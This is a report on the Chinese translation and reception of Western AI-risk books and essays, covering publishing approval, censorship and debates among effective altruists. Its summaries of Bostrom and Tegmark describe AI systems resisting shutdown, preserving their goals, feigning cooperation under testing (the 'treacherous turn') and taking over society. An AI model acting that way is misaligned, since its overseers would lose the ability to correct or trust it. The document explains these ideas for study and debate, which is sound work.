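# Translation and reception of Western AI risk books and ideas in China

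## The books, their arguments and the Chinese media they entered

Since the mid-2010s, several Western authors have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and end humanity. Chinese publishers have released translations of several of their books, and Chinese newsletters, forum users and video makers have retold their essays. Four books contain most of the argument: *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark, *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. Chinese readers encountered these works through state-licensed publishers and on platforms that the state holds responsible for what users post. This report examines whether those readers came to share the worry or dismissed it as Western alarmism.

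### Bostrom's argument

*Superintelligence* sets out the basic argument that the other works build on or dispute. It is about an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually all domains.

Bostrom begins with how a machine might quickly become superintelligent. The mathematician I. J. Good had named the idea in 1965, in a passage that Tegmark (2017) quotes. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat every human at such activities could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Bostrom expressed this as a ratio, which Grace (2014) explained to an online reading group in *Superintelligence 6*. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals "optimization power" (the effort going into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself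 starts to supply most of the effort.

The crossover matters because increases in the system's intelligence can then speed up its further improvement. If effort after the crossover is cI, where I is intelligence and c is a constant, and recalcitrance stays at a constant R, then dI/dt = cI/R. Intelligence therefore grows exponentially, with a doubling time of R ln 2 / c. Growth is faster than exponential if recalcitrance falls as the system improves, and linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to I. Bostrom thought that the passage from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though decades remained possible.

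This is the most disputed part of the book. Grace doubted that any single project would get near the crossover. In Grace's example, if Google made web search 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company's next improvement would come only 0.05% faster. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) collected other doubts. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate skills, so there is no one place to improve it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might stop machines from improving further, as it may have stopped brains.

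Bostrom's case that such a machine would be dangerous depends on two claims about goals as well as on its speed. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called one of them the orthogonality thesis. It states that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. "Intelligence" here means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be extremely skilled in this sense and have no goal except counting the grains of sand on Boracay. To the objection that a truly intelligent being would see how worthless this goal is, Bostrom replies that a fully rational being might, but a machine could be bad at moral insight and still be very good at achieving its goals. Bostrom claims only that such minds are possible, which leaves open how hard it would be to give a machine decent goals.

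The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell answered that the program might understand the trouble but would give it no weight unless someone had written it into the program's goal.

Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal, so very different machines would probably pursue the same ones. Brundage lists five from the book: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even without a survival instinct, a machine would have reason to avoid being switched off, because it can do more for its goal tomorrow if it still exists. It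 would also have reason to keep its goals unchanged, since a machine with new goals would no longer work for the old ones. Bostrom grants exceptions, such as a machine that alters its goals to make its promises credible to others.

Together, these ideas make testing unreliable, which is the point of the "treacherous turn". In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom imagines decades in which smarter systems prove safer, as cars crash less and military robots hit fewer bystanders. Researchers then test a general AI in a sealed environment and release it because it cooperates. But a machine with bad goals has reason to cooperate while it is weak, since its makers would otherwise shut it down, and it stops cooperating once it is strong enough. It need not have planned this from the start. A machine built to make its sponsor happy might give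 good service for years, until it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal better.

If good behaviour in the laboratory proves so little, developers must get a machine's motives right before it becomes powerful. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same reading group, lists the four ways Bostrom considers of doing this. Programmers could write the values in directly, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. They could give the machine goals so narrow that it has little reason to interfere with the wider world. They could specify a procedure by which the machine works out what people value. Or they could start from a mind with decent motives, such as an emulated human brain, and make it smarter. Researchers now use "alignment" for the general problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Bostrom offered no finished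 solution. On Brundage's reading, the book shows that people can no longer ignore the risk, which is a weaker claim than that machines will kill us.

### What Tegmark, Russell and Ord add

In *The Third Stage Of Life?*, an excerpt from *Life 3.0*, Tegmark sorts living things by how much of themselves they can design. Life 1.0, such as a bacterium, evolves both its hardware (the body) and its software (whatever controls its behaviour). A bacterium doesn't learn to swim towards sugar, because its DNA fixes that behaviour from the start. Life 2.0, meaning humans, has an evolved body but designs much of its software by learning. Tegmark estimates that the brain's connections store about 100 terabytes, compared with about one gigabyte in the DNA. Life 3.0 would design its hardware too, and advanced AI might be the first example.

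The book opens with a story about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a company, and its AI, Prometheus. They launch it at nine on a Friday morning. By ten it has redesigned itself once, and by nightfall version 10.0 is ready to earn money doing small online jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The Omegas move on to animated films, which bring in over $100 million a day within three months, and then to inventions, which they release through front companies. Next they start free news channels, which win people's trust before trying to persuade them. Voters everywhere elect parties with seven slogans, the first being "Democracy", and a corporate charity eventually becomes the world's government.

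In the story that opens *Life 3.0*, the Omegas take over using Prometheus, an AI they own. They fear it might break out, so they keep it off the internet and run its code inside sealed simulated computers, and it does not rebel. Readers who come to the subject through this book therefore first meet the question of who holds power, and only later Bostrom's question of whether people would hold it at all.

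Russell criticises how AI is engineered. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes a "standard model" in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. People can almost never state their objectives completely and correctly, and a more capable machine will pursue a faulty objective more effectively. Russell gives the everyday example of a social media algorithm told to maximise clicks, which can learn to change users so that their clicks become more predictable. *Human Compatible* instead proposes three principles: the machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour.

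A robot that is uncertain what its owner wants has a reason to leave its off switch alone, whereas one that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting. In an invented example, a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would value some action at +10 and a 40% chance that the owner would value it at −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the robot first gives the owner a chance to switch it off, and the owner does so exactly when the action would be bad, the expected value is 6. This result depends on the owner knowing what they want and acting on it. Russell also leaves open how a machine should weigh the preferences of many people at once, or preferences that it could itself change.

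The charge of alarmism is not specific to China. Russell responds at length to Western colleagues who dismiss AI risk altogether. One is Andrew Ng, who compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars while he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* covers existential risks in general, not only AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a 2020 forum post by a user called MichaelA, quotes the book's definition of an existential risk as one "that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes extinction, as well as a collapse or tyranny from which humanity could never recover. Ord puts the chance of such a catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. These are his own judgements, and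 he warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA thought even that range was too precise, and could not tell whether the 1 in 10 covers only AI that seizes power or also people misusing AI that obeys them.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, from February 2024, Ord described the changes in AI risk since the book as mixed. Language models had absorbed a great deal about human values and were not by nature goal-seeking agents, though Ord expected people to build agents out of them. Competition between the largest technology companies had made the risk worse. Governments and scientists had begun to pay attention. Bengio, whose doubts Brundage had quoted, was by then warning of the danger.

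### Four later essays

Newer arguments have mostly reached China as essays, which are free online and quick to summarise. During a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Calvin Duff collected over 60 mainland Chinese media sources on four of these essays (*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, AI Frontiers, 2026).

- Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), calls it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to handle the full range of human intellectual tasks, will arrive by 2027, and wants an American Manhattan Project to keep the United States ahead.
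- In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may deter one another from building superintelligence.
- "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario of a race to superintelligence between the United States and China.
- "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sets out the main risks of "powerful AI" and possible defences, and treats the Chinese Communist Party as one of the threats.

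Western critics also questioned these works. Kannegieter (2024) argued that Aschenbrenner's timeline rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. For a Chinese editor, a faithful retelling is politically awkward because rivalry with China is a central theme of all four works. A summary of the orthogonality thesis does not raise this problem.

### How a foreign book gets a Chinese book number

Only state-licensed publishing houses may issue books in mainland China. There are fewer than 600, all owned or controlled by the state. Private companies do much of the commercial work, buying foreign rights, hiring translators and marketing the books, but they must partner with a licensed house. The house registers the rights contract with the copyright authorities, and the registration number appears on the copyright page.

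The publisher also has to get the topic approved, first internally and then as part of its publishing plan. Subjects such as national leaders, Party history, defence, and ethnic and religious affairs require a separate filing with the authorities. A book about machine intelligence would not ordinarily require this filing, though a chapter on Chinese surveillance might worry an editor. Three levels of staff then check the manuscript's language, facts and politics: the responsible editor, the head of the editorial department, and the editor-in-chief or a deputy. The State Council's publishing regulations ban broad classes of content, such as anything that harms national unity or "social order", so much depends on what a cautious editor thinks a superior might object to.

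Finally, the publisher applies for an ISBN, known in China as a book number (书号). The National Press and Publication Administration issues these numbers and has been part of the Party's Central Propaganda Department since 2018. No shop can lawfully sell a mainland book without one. After publication, the regulator can still order a recall or punish the publisher. Publishers in Taiwan and Hong Kong operate outside this system, so their traditional-character editions do not make a book available on the mainland.

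### The platforms

An essay needs no book number, so it can appear in Chinese within a day, usually on a WeChat public account, a channel in the messaging app that sends articles to subscribers. WeChat shows an article's view count only up to 100,000 and then displays "100,000+", so any view total for the most popular articles is partly a guess.

Zhihu is a question-and-answer site where users write long replies and vote them up, so it is a good place to find debate. Bilibili is a video site where viewers' comments move across the picture as it plays. Weibo is a public microblog, similar to X, with a closely watched list of trending topics. On Douban, people rate and review books and films. A book's Douban page is often the best public evidence of who read a translation, though it covers only readers who rate it. Users of these sites are generally younger and more urban than the population,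 so they are not a representative sample of the country.

### Censorship and self-censorship

State censorship occurs when an authority forbids something, by withholding a book number, blocking a website, or ordering a platform to delete a post. Self-censorship is leaving out material for fear of penalties, without being ordered to. Much of the censorship on Chinese platforms falls between the two. The law holds the companies responsible for what users publish, so they run their own keyword filters and employ moderators, who tend to delete more than they have been told to.

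A cut in a translation does not by itself show whether censors required it or editors chose it, or for what reason. The financial news provider Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay without the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks writers and editors most likely choose such cuts themselves, because the English originals appear to be freely accessible in China and some Chinese articles openly discuss the passages on China. This is reasonable evidence against a blanket ban on the subject but weaker evidence about any single article, since censors may tolerate an English text that few people open and still object to the same paragraph in a Chinese outlet with a large audience. Duff also suggests that editors may make cuts because readers of technology news care more about the technology than about geopolitics.

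### Available, read, taken seriously, accepted

Saying that an idea "has reached China" can mean four things. A work is available if someone on the mainland can lawfully buy it or open it in Chinese. A copyright page or a working link can establish this. It is read if people get through it. Sales, ratings and view counts are some evidence of this, but buyers may not read what they buy, and a view may last only a few seconds. It is taken seriously if people use its reasons, test them or argue against them. It is accepted if people come to believe its conclusion or act as though they do.

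Reaching one level does not guarantee reaching the next. An editor who publishes a neutral summary of an essay on WeChat found it worth retelling but may not agree with it. Someone who rejects an argument may still have studied it closely. Grace, for example, led a reading group through Bostrom's book section by section and thought the case for a fast intelligence explosion did not hold up. Conversely, someone can pick up a fear of runaway machines from a headline without ever opening the book.

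## The Chinese editions and who backed them

Chinese readers could probably find one long statement of the argument online before any of these books had a Chinese edition. The website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on AI risk, hosts *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素* (2006), a translation of the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

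The file has no translator's name or translation date, but its heading narrows the period. The heading describes the text as a draft of 31 August 2006 and also as already published in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that came out in 2008. It also uses MIRI's old name, the Singularity Institute, which the organisation dropped in 2013. The translator probably worked between 2008 and 2013, although someone could have copied the old name later. The body still has "pages XXX–YYY" where a page reference should be, so the translator was using the draft and not the printed book. Bostrom's name appears in two Chinese spellings and Moore's law has become Moore's "theorem", so it doesn't look as if a professional editor checked the translation.

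### What Yudkowsky's chapter argues

Yudkowsky begins by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. One reason is that they imagine other minds as human. In a 1996 experiment, the psychologists Barrett and Keil studied people who firmly believed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. When these people retold a story about God saving someone from drowning, they described a being in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same story about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp and made the same mistake, though less often. Yudkowsky concludes that people who know an AI is not human will still picture it as human. He adds that two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

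In the chapter, Yudkowsky calls a related error the "giant cheesecake fallacy". Someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so the future will be full of cheesecake. This skips the question of whether the machine would choose to bake one. Yudkowsky finds the same gap in both pessimistic and hopeful arguments, since an AI's ability to wipe out humanity or cure diseases does not show that it would choose to do either.

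An AI's choices depend on what its makers build, and the makers can fail in two ways. One is technical failure, in which the code doesn't do what they intended. Yudkowsky's example is a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It worked on the researchers' own photographs but failed on the Pentagon's, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. The story is probably a legend, but this kind of error is real. An AI trained to value smiling faces could go wrong in the same way and, if it became powerful enough, might cover the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles.

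In a philosophical failure, the makers succeed in building the wrong thing. Yudkowsky's example is communism, whose first supporters he describes as intelligent, well-meaning people who wrongly expected it to improve workers' lives. A programmer who wrote a favourite political system into an AI would be giving it a means instead of an end, and the AI could not drop the system after learning that it made people miserable. Yudkowsky makes the same point about liberalism and anarchism. The translation keeps the whole passage, including a remark that power corrupted the communists who came to rule. A mainland publisher would have had an obvious reason to cut the passage, but the translation was posted on an American website and so didn't need a book number.

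The chapter also draws its version of the intelligence explosion from nuclear physics. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite and slowly withdrew its control rods. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When k is below 1, a chain reaction dies away. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006. Each generation took about a tenth of a second, so there were 1,200 generations in two minutes. Since 1.0006^1200 is roughly 2, the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because a few of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out immediately, the reaction would have doubled about every tenth of a second.

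Yudkowsky asks what would happen if each improvement an AI made to itself led, on average, to k further improvements. At k = 0.9994, one improvement would lead to about 1,700 in all before the chain stopped. At k = 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. Steady progress by researchers could therefore produce a sudden jump once k passed 1. The analogy with Fermi's nuclear pile shows that such a threshold is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that AI has one, because Fermi could calculate in advance which layer of the pile would take k to 1, and nobody could do that for software. k would also fall if further improvements became harder to make, which Bostrom calls rising recalcitrance. Yudkowsky admits he has no precise theory, and defends assuming a large jump partly because it is the cautious assumption for planning.

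The advice at the end of the chapter is very different from what Yudkowsky recommends today, so a Chinese reader who knew only the chapter would have the wrong idea of what he now wants governments to do. In the chapter, he dismisses plans that need everyone to cooperate as unworkable, and opposes legal limits on using supercomputers for AI research because ordinary computers would soon be just as powerful. He hopes instead that a small, well-funded group will make the first powerful AI "friendly", meaning that it does not want to harm people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares in 2025, calls for an international ban on building superintelligence.

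### The printed editions

Five of the Western books had mainland editions by 2023.

| Book | Chinese title | Publisher and year | Translator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Superintelligence* | 超级智能:路线图、危险性与应对策略 | CITIC Press, 2015 | Zhang Tiwei (张体伟) and Zhang Yuqing (张玉青) |
| *Life 3.0* | 生命3.0:人工智能时代人类的进化与重生 | Zhejiang Education Publishing House, 2018 | Wang Jieshu (汪婕舒) |
| *Human Compatible* | AI新生:破解人机共存密码 | CITIC Press, 2020 | Zhang Yi (张羿) |
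| *The Precipice* | 危崖 | Publisher unconfirmed; out by 2022 | Unconfirmed |
| *The Alignment Problem* | 人机对齐:如何让人工智能学习人类价值观 | Hunan Science and Technology Press, 2023 | Tang Lu (唐璐) |

*Superintelligence* came out in Chinese within a year of the English original, before AI was a popular subject in China. CITIC Press, which belongs to the state-owned CITIC Group and is known for business and popular science books, soon added another title on the same theme, *The Technological Singularity* by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics in London. China Daily's *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time* (2016) reported that people in the Chinese technology industry were hotly discussing such ideas. Two months earlier, the program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Shanahan told the newspaper that human-level AI might or might not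 arrive, but that if it did, a much more capable AI would quickly follow, bringing both benefits and threats.

Publishers buy the rights to foreign books because they expect to sell copies, so these editions are evidence of what editors thought the market wanted. The subtitles suggest how they hoped to sell them. CITIC kept close to Bostrom's subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies", but replaced Russell's, "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control", with a phrase that means "cracking the code of human–machine coexistence". The main title of Russell's book, AI新生, means something like "AI: new life". Tegmark's "Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" became "humanity's evolution and rebirth in the age of artificial intelligence". A shopper who saw only the covers of the Russell and Tegmark editions might well have expected optimistic books. Marketing is enough to explain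 this, without supposing that a censor objected to the word "control".

*The Alignment Problem*, by the American writer Brian Christian, is the least apocalyptic of the five. It is a history of attempts to make machine-learning systems do what people want, and many of the failures in it are ordinary ones, such as biased software. The book came out in English in 2020. By the time the Chinese edition appeared, ChatGPT had made the subject much easier to explain to general readers.

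CITIC released the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible* in about September 2020, but in October English-speaking readers were still asking online why there was no Chinese translation. A year later, *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021), from Russell's research group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, listed editions in Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Ukrainian. It covered only recent releases and did not include the Chinese edition, which was by then a year old. The title AI新生 does appear in the list, but it refers to the Japanese edition, translated by Nobuhiko Matsui for Misuzu Shobo. The Chinese edition has the same title, so anyone who searches for it will find both books.

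Taiwan has a separate translation of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in traditional characters, 超智慧:AI風險的最佳解答, by Tang Chengwei (唐澄暐). The subtitle means "the best answer to AI risk", though Bostrom offered no finished solution. The Taiwanese bookseller Tenlong links to the translation from its page for the 2016 English reprint.

A Hong Kong librarian recommended this edition, Bostrom's *超智慧*, to the public in 2025, more than ten years after Bostrom's arguments first appeared in print. The librarian admitted to never having thought seriously about superintelligence before, assuming it was decades away. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones, and the librarian began to wonder whether superintelligence might be only a few years off. This is one reader, outside the mainland, but it is a clear case of someone taking the book seriously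 because of a Chinese technical success.

### Who recommended them

Chinese publishers rely heavily on endorsements. They print the names of well-known people on the cover or on a paper band around it, and often commission a preface. Endorsing a book requires little of the endorser and normally means recommending that people read it, which doesn't imply agreeing with it.

The best-known recommendation of *Superintelligence* in China came from Bill Gates in March 2015 at the Boao Forum, an annual meeting of politicians and executives on the island of Hainan. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, was interviewing Gates and Elon Musk. When Li asked about Musk's warnings on AI, Gates said that he shared the concern and highly recommended Bostrom's book. The Chinese edition had been out for only a few weeks, so this was well-timed publicity for its publisher, CITIC. There is no sign that the recommendation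 changed anything at Baidu, whose chief scientist at the time, Andrew Ng, was sceptical of such warnings.

Two leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-supported research institute that builds large AI models, endorsed the Chinese translation of Russell's book. Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, was then BAAI's director, and Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist and former technology executive, was its chair. The endorsements reportedly date from 2021, but the translation was published in 2020, so either they came after publication or the reported date is slightly off.

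Zhang also discussed the book and the safety of AGI with Russell at one of China's leading AI conferences. That discussion is better evidence than a name on a cover, because Zhang had to engage with the argument in front of other researchers. Huang went further and co-wrote a paper on the risks of AGI. Their own institute was trying to build more general AI systems, so neither could easily dismiss the subject as a foreign worry about technology China did not have.

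Their support did not quickly change what Chinese researchers worked on. In early 2022, many AI safety researchers in China worked on robustness (keeping a system reliable in unfamiliar conditions) or interpretability (finding out how a system reaches its outputs). Fewer worked on how to specify a machine's goals, the central problem of Russell's book. The same was largely true in the West at the time, so this is weak evidence of resistance particular to China.

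Several years after *Life 3.0* was translated into Chinese, Tegmark spoke at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) in Beijing. Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023) describes the event, held that June. The institute's head, Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, chaired the conversation, and the announcement introduced Tegmark as author of *Life 3.0*. An invitation to speak is not an endorsement of the speaker's book, but the book was evidently a good enough introduction for an audience at one of China's top universities.

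### Harari's larger audience

Many more Chinese readers have probably come across a version of these ideas through the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. CITIC published *Homo Deus* as 未来简史 ("A Brief History of the Future") in 2017, after *Sapiens* had made Harari a bestselling author in China, and it sold very well. *Nexus* followed as 智人之上 in 2024. The English blurb on its Douban page calls AI "a new information network that threatens to annihilate us".

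Harari's main worries differ from Bostrom's. *Homo Deus* is mostly about people who lose their economic value and hand their decisions over to algorithms. But it also describes a superintelligence that destroys humanity after someone asks it to calculate pi, and *Nexus* retells Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. Each book gives the subject a few pages out of several hundred. Someone who finished *Nexus* would know roughly what the alignment problem is but would not have seen the arguments that it is hard to solve.

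Harari's audience is larger, but by how much is unknown because no reliable sales totals for the five books in the table appear to be public. Chinese publishers seldom release audited sales, and OpenBook, the Beijing company that tracks the market, sells its detailed figures to the trade. The number of Douban ratings a book has gives a rough ranking at best. Douban also has separate pages for different editions, so a score for Tegmark's English paperback (2018) does not show how readers received the Chinese translation.

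### Possible cuts, and a book whose status is unclear

No one appears to have published a systematic comparison of any of these Chinese editions with its English original. The removal of the paragraph on the Communist Party from Amodei's essay is documented. Mainland editors are known to remove passages from books, but no specific cuts to these books have been documented. A comparison could sensibly start with Ord's discussion of permanent tyranny and Harari's long treatment of Stalin's Soviet Union.

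Page counts are a poor substitute for comparing the texts themselves. The Hebrew University's catalogue entry for the Chinese edition of Harari's *Nexus* gives 230 pages, against 492 for the American one. Chinese text is more compact than English and page sizes vary, which would explain some of the gap, and the lower figure could be a cataloguing mistake. The gap is therefore only a reason to compare the two editions.

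It is also unclear whether *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had a mainland or Taiwanese edition as of early December 2026. Even if a publisher had bought the mainland rights, the book would still need approval before it could be published there. A mainland editor might worry more about Yudkowsky and Soares's central demand than about their prediction of extinction, because they want governments, including China's, to stop a technology that Beijing has made a national priority. Bostrom and Russell, by contrast, mostly discuss what researchers should do.

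## The dispute over whether and how to translate

While Chinese publishers were buying the rights to these books, some Western effective altruists argued against translating them, at least for the time being, even though they were among the people who most wanted the ideas to spread. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good, was an early backer of work on AI risk.

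### Todd's case for waiting

Benjamin Todd (2018) made the best-known argument for delay in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. He had lived in China for almost a year and spent another researching how effective altruism might develop there. He gave four reasons to wait.

His main worry was what he called "lock in", where early messages are hard to change because old articles stay online and people rarely revise a first impression. For example, 80,000 Hours had become known for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Years later, many people still took this to be its main advice, although the organisation had often said otherwise. In China, there was also a risk of censorship.

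Todd also thought translators would struggle with nuance. The literal Chinese term for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, suggests a lot of self-sacrifice, sounds foreign and ends in the characters for "-ism", like the name of a political ideology. One candidate for "existential risk" looked much like the name of a computer game. The examples needed changing too. Chinese writers draw more on history and ancient quotations, so Todd suggested quoting Mozi, who taught "universal concern" around 400 BC, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Appeals for African charities would also work badly in a country where few people donate abroad and foreign nonprofits are not allowed to raise funds.

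The English material was going out of date as well. *Doing Good Better* (2015), by the philosopher William MacAskill, was the obvious book to translate, but Todd thought it said too much about charity and global health. By 2018 he and other leaders of effective altruism considered catastrophic risks and new technologies more urgent.

Finally, Todd thought mass outreach was a poor way to spread complicated ideas in any language, because it oversimplifies them. He also expected more from a few committed people than from a large audience. Someone who donates 20% of their income instead of 2%, and does so ten times more effectively, achieves a hundred times as much.

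Todd proposed talking to people individually instead, starting with friends, existing members who spoke the language, and their contacts with relevant expertise. Once the community had about 100 people, they could begin writing and test their drafts on one another. They would publish only after that, preferably books and podcasts rather than short news articles. He suggested imagining that MacAskill was Chinese and asking what he would have written.

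One commenter objected that most of this was an argument against mass publicity, not against translation. Leaders of small local groups were asking for texts in their own languages to use privately. The commenter added that a translation might convey the ideas more accurately than new material written by people who had just encountered them. Todd replied that in practice nobody translates a lot of material and then keeps it within a small group.

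Experience in Europe offered some support to both sides. Organisers in Germany and Switzerland agreed with Todd. *Doing Good Better* and a book by Singer had come out in German, while most of the advanced material remained in English, and journalists kept asking about donations and quoting Singer's views on infanticide. A Czech organiser had done well with a few translated articles and some conferences, and warned that volunteers who are told to wait may lose interest. But the organiser agreed that China was extremely difficult and far from typical, so the Czech success is weak evidence about what would work there.

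Todd later became more favourable to expansion. In a comment on his own post, he wrote that he might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures, and that the movement was now better prepared to enter new languages. He still thought the argument had been important for China, Russia and Arabic-speaking countries. He wished he had put more stress on building a capable native-language team after the waiting, and then investing heavily in it. He cited the Tianxia Fellowship, a programme in China, as an example of doing this well.

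### The case for translating

In October 2020, a user of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, was among the readers who asked for a Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, not knowing that one was already out. The user reasoned that China was about to invest heavily in AI, so its researchers should be able to read Russell's case, but wondered whether the influential ones all read English anyway.

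One participant repeated Todd's warnings and argued that AI risk was as easy to garble as effective altruism, but also noted that Todd had made an exception for books aimed at a niche audience, which arguably include *Human Compatible*. Another argued that nobody loses when a rival learns about alignment, because an AI that its owners cannot control is a new enemy rather than a new capability. On this view, no army would want such an AI, just as no one wants a bridge that might fall down.

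Two years later the argument had moved on to which texts to translate first. A new charitable fund, the Future Fund, had held a competition for project ideas, and one winner proposed translating effective altruist works, beginning with the movement's introductory website, 80,000 Hours' main articles and Ord's *The Precipice*. In *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, jskatt (2022) wrote that the priority should instead be AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on alignment.

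The reason was that someone who wants to do good would otherwise have to come to like effective altruism, then decide that alignment is important, and then want to work on it. If half of the remaining readers took each of these three steps (an invented figure), only one in eight would get to the end, and that person would find almost no training in Chinese. On jskatt's account, a reader can see the point of alignment without any of this, and only has to understand why AI might be extremely dangerous and why advanced systems might arrive soon.

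jskatt also suggested that alignment texts might be less risky to translate, without explaining why. Several of Todd's objections do become weaker. A paper on how to specify a machine's goals can leave out altruism, African charities and foreign fundraising. But the problem of dating gets worse, since AI changes quickly. The Chinese version of Yudkowsky's chapter on MIRI's website still gives advice that he has since abandoned.

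That same month Eli Rose of the American funder Open Philanthropy offered to pay people to translate online articles about AI safety and effective altruism. Rose compared a translator to a "miniature copy of the author" who could choose the one article in a hundred that had turned out best. Rose no longer saw a reason to delay translations into French, Spanish or Japanese, but agreed with Todd that politically riskier languages needed caution. The call listed 13 languages of particular interest, including Russian and Arabic but not Chinese, although the list was not meant to exclude any language. By November 2023 the programme had made about 40 grants totalling about $950,000, according to *Update to Open Philanthropy’s Translation Program* (2023).

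### Concordia's lectures

By then Concordia AI (安远, Anyuan), an organisation in Beijing, was already combining the two approaches. It advises on AI safety and supports researchers in the field. *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its English newsletter, describes the organisation as independent of any government or political group.

A Concordia analyst answered jskatt's question by saying that Concordia had just finished a lecture series on AI alignment, which the analyst called the first in China. The speakers were Max Tegmark, Brian Christian (who wrote *The Alignment Problem*), and the alignment researchers Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano, David Krueger and Jacob Steinhardt. To promote the lectures, Concordia translated several alignment works into Chinese.

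This was close to what jskatt wanted, since the lectures were about alignment, not effective altruism. It also met some of Todd's concerns, because researchers were presenting their own current views and the translations brought people to a talk, so people didn't have to be persuaded by the translations alone. The analyst did not say how many people attended or which works Concordia translated, so the series is evidence that the material was available, but not of how many people it reached. Volunteers were also translating the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research.

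### Lao Mein's complaint

In April 2023 a Chinese LessWrong user called Lao Mein, who had worked at small technology companies, argued in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* that these efforts were failing. Lao Mein described Chinese AI safety forums as populated mostly by expatriates, or by people outside China, who repeated Western ideas in English. Lao Mein could find only one group doing technical alignment work, and its founder was paying for everything himself. Lao Mein wrote "I see no field" after more than five years of effort by Chinese effective altruists to build one.

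In the comments, Lao Mein said that people in China were put off by altruism, not by the idea of dangerous AI. They did not find the idea strange, but after talking about it and thinking it over briefly, they mostly forgot it. When Lao Mein raised it with coworkers, they usually said that it sounded interesting and that they might change jobs if a company working on it paid well. Chinese people Lao Mein knew thought an American who went to college to change the world was childishly naive. Lao Mein also said that people held volunteering in contempt, because anyone whose time was valuable would charge for it, and that even uploading minds to computers would be easier to promote than ending factory farming.

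Lao Mein's objection was different from Todd's. Todd thought effective altruism needed better Chinese words and Chinese examples, such as Mozi. If Lao Mein was right, readers disliked the ideas themselves, and a perfect translation would only make those ideas clearer.

A month later, Lao Mein's *AI Safety in China* (2023) called effective altruism "a toxic brand" there and estimated that 10 to 20 people in the country had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates. Lao Mein advised dropping the connection to effective altruism and paying researchers well to work on alignment, because a well-paid field gains prestige. Lao Mein argued that ten graduates doing technical work in Shanghai would do more to build the field than ten expatriates in Beijing trying to recruit for it, and that this would eventually affect policy too, because the Chinese government listens to its experts.

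### The replies

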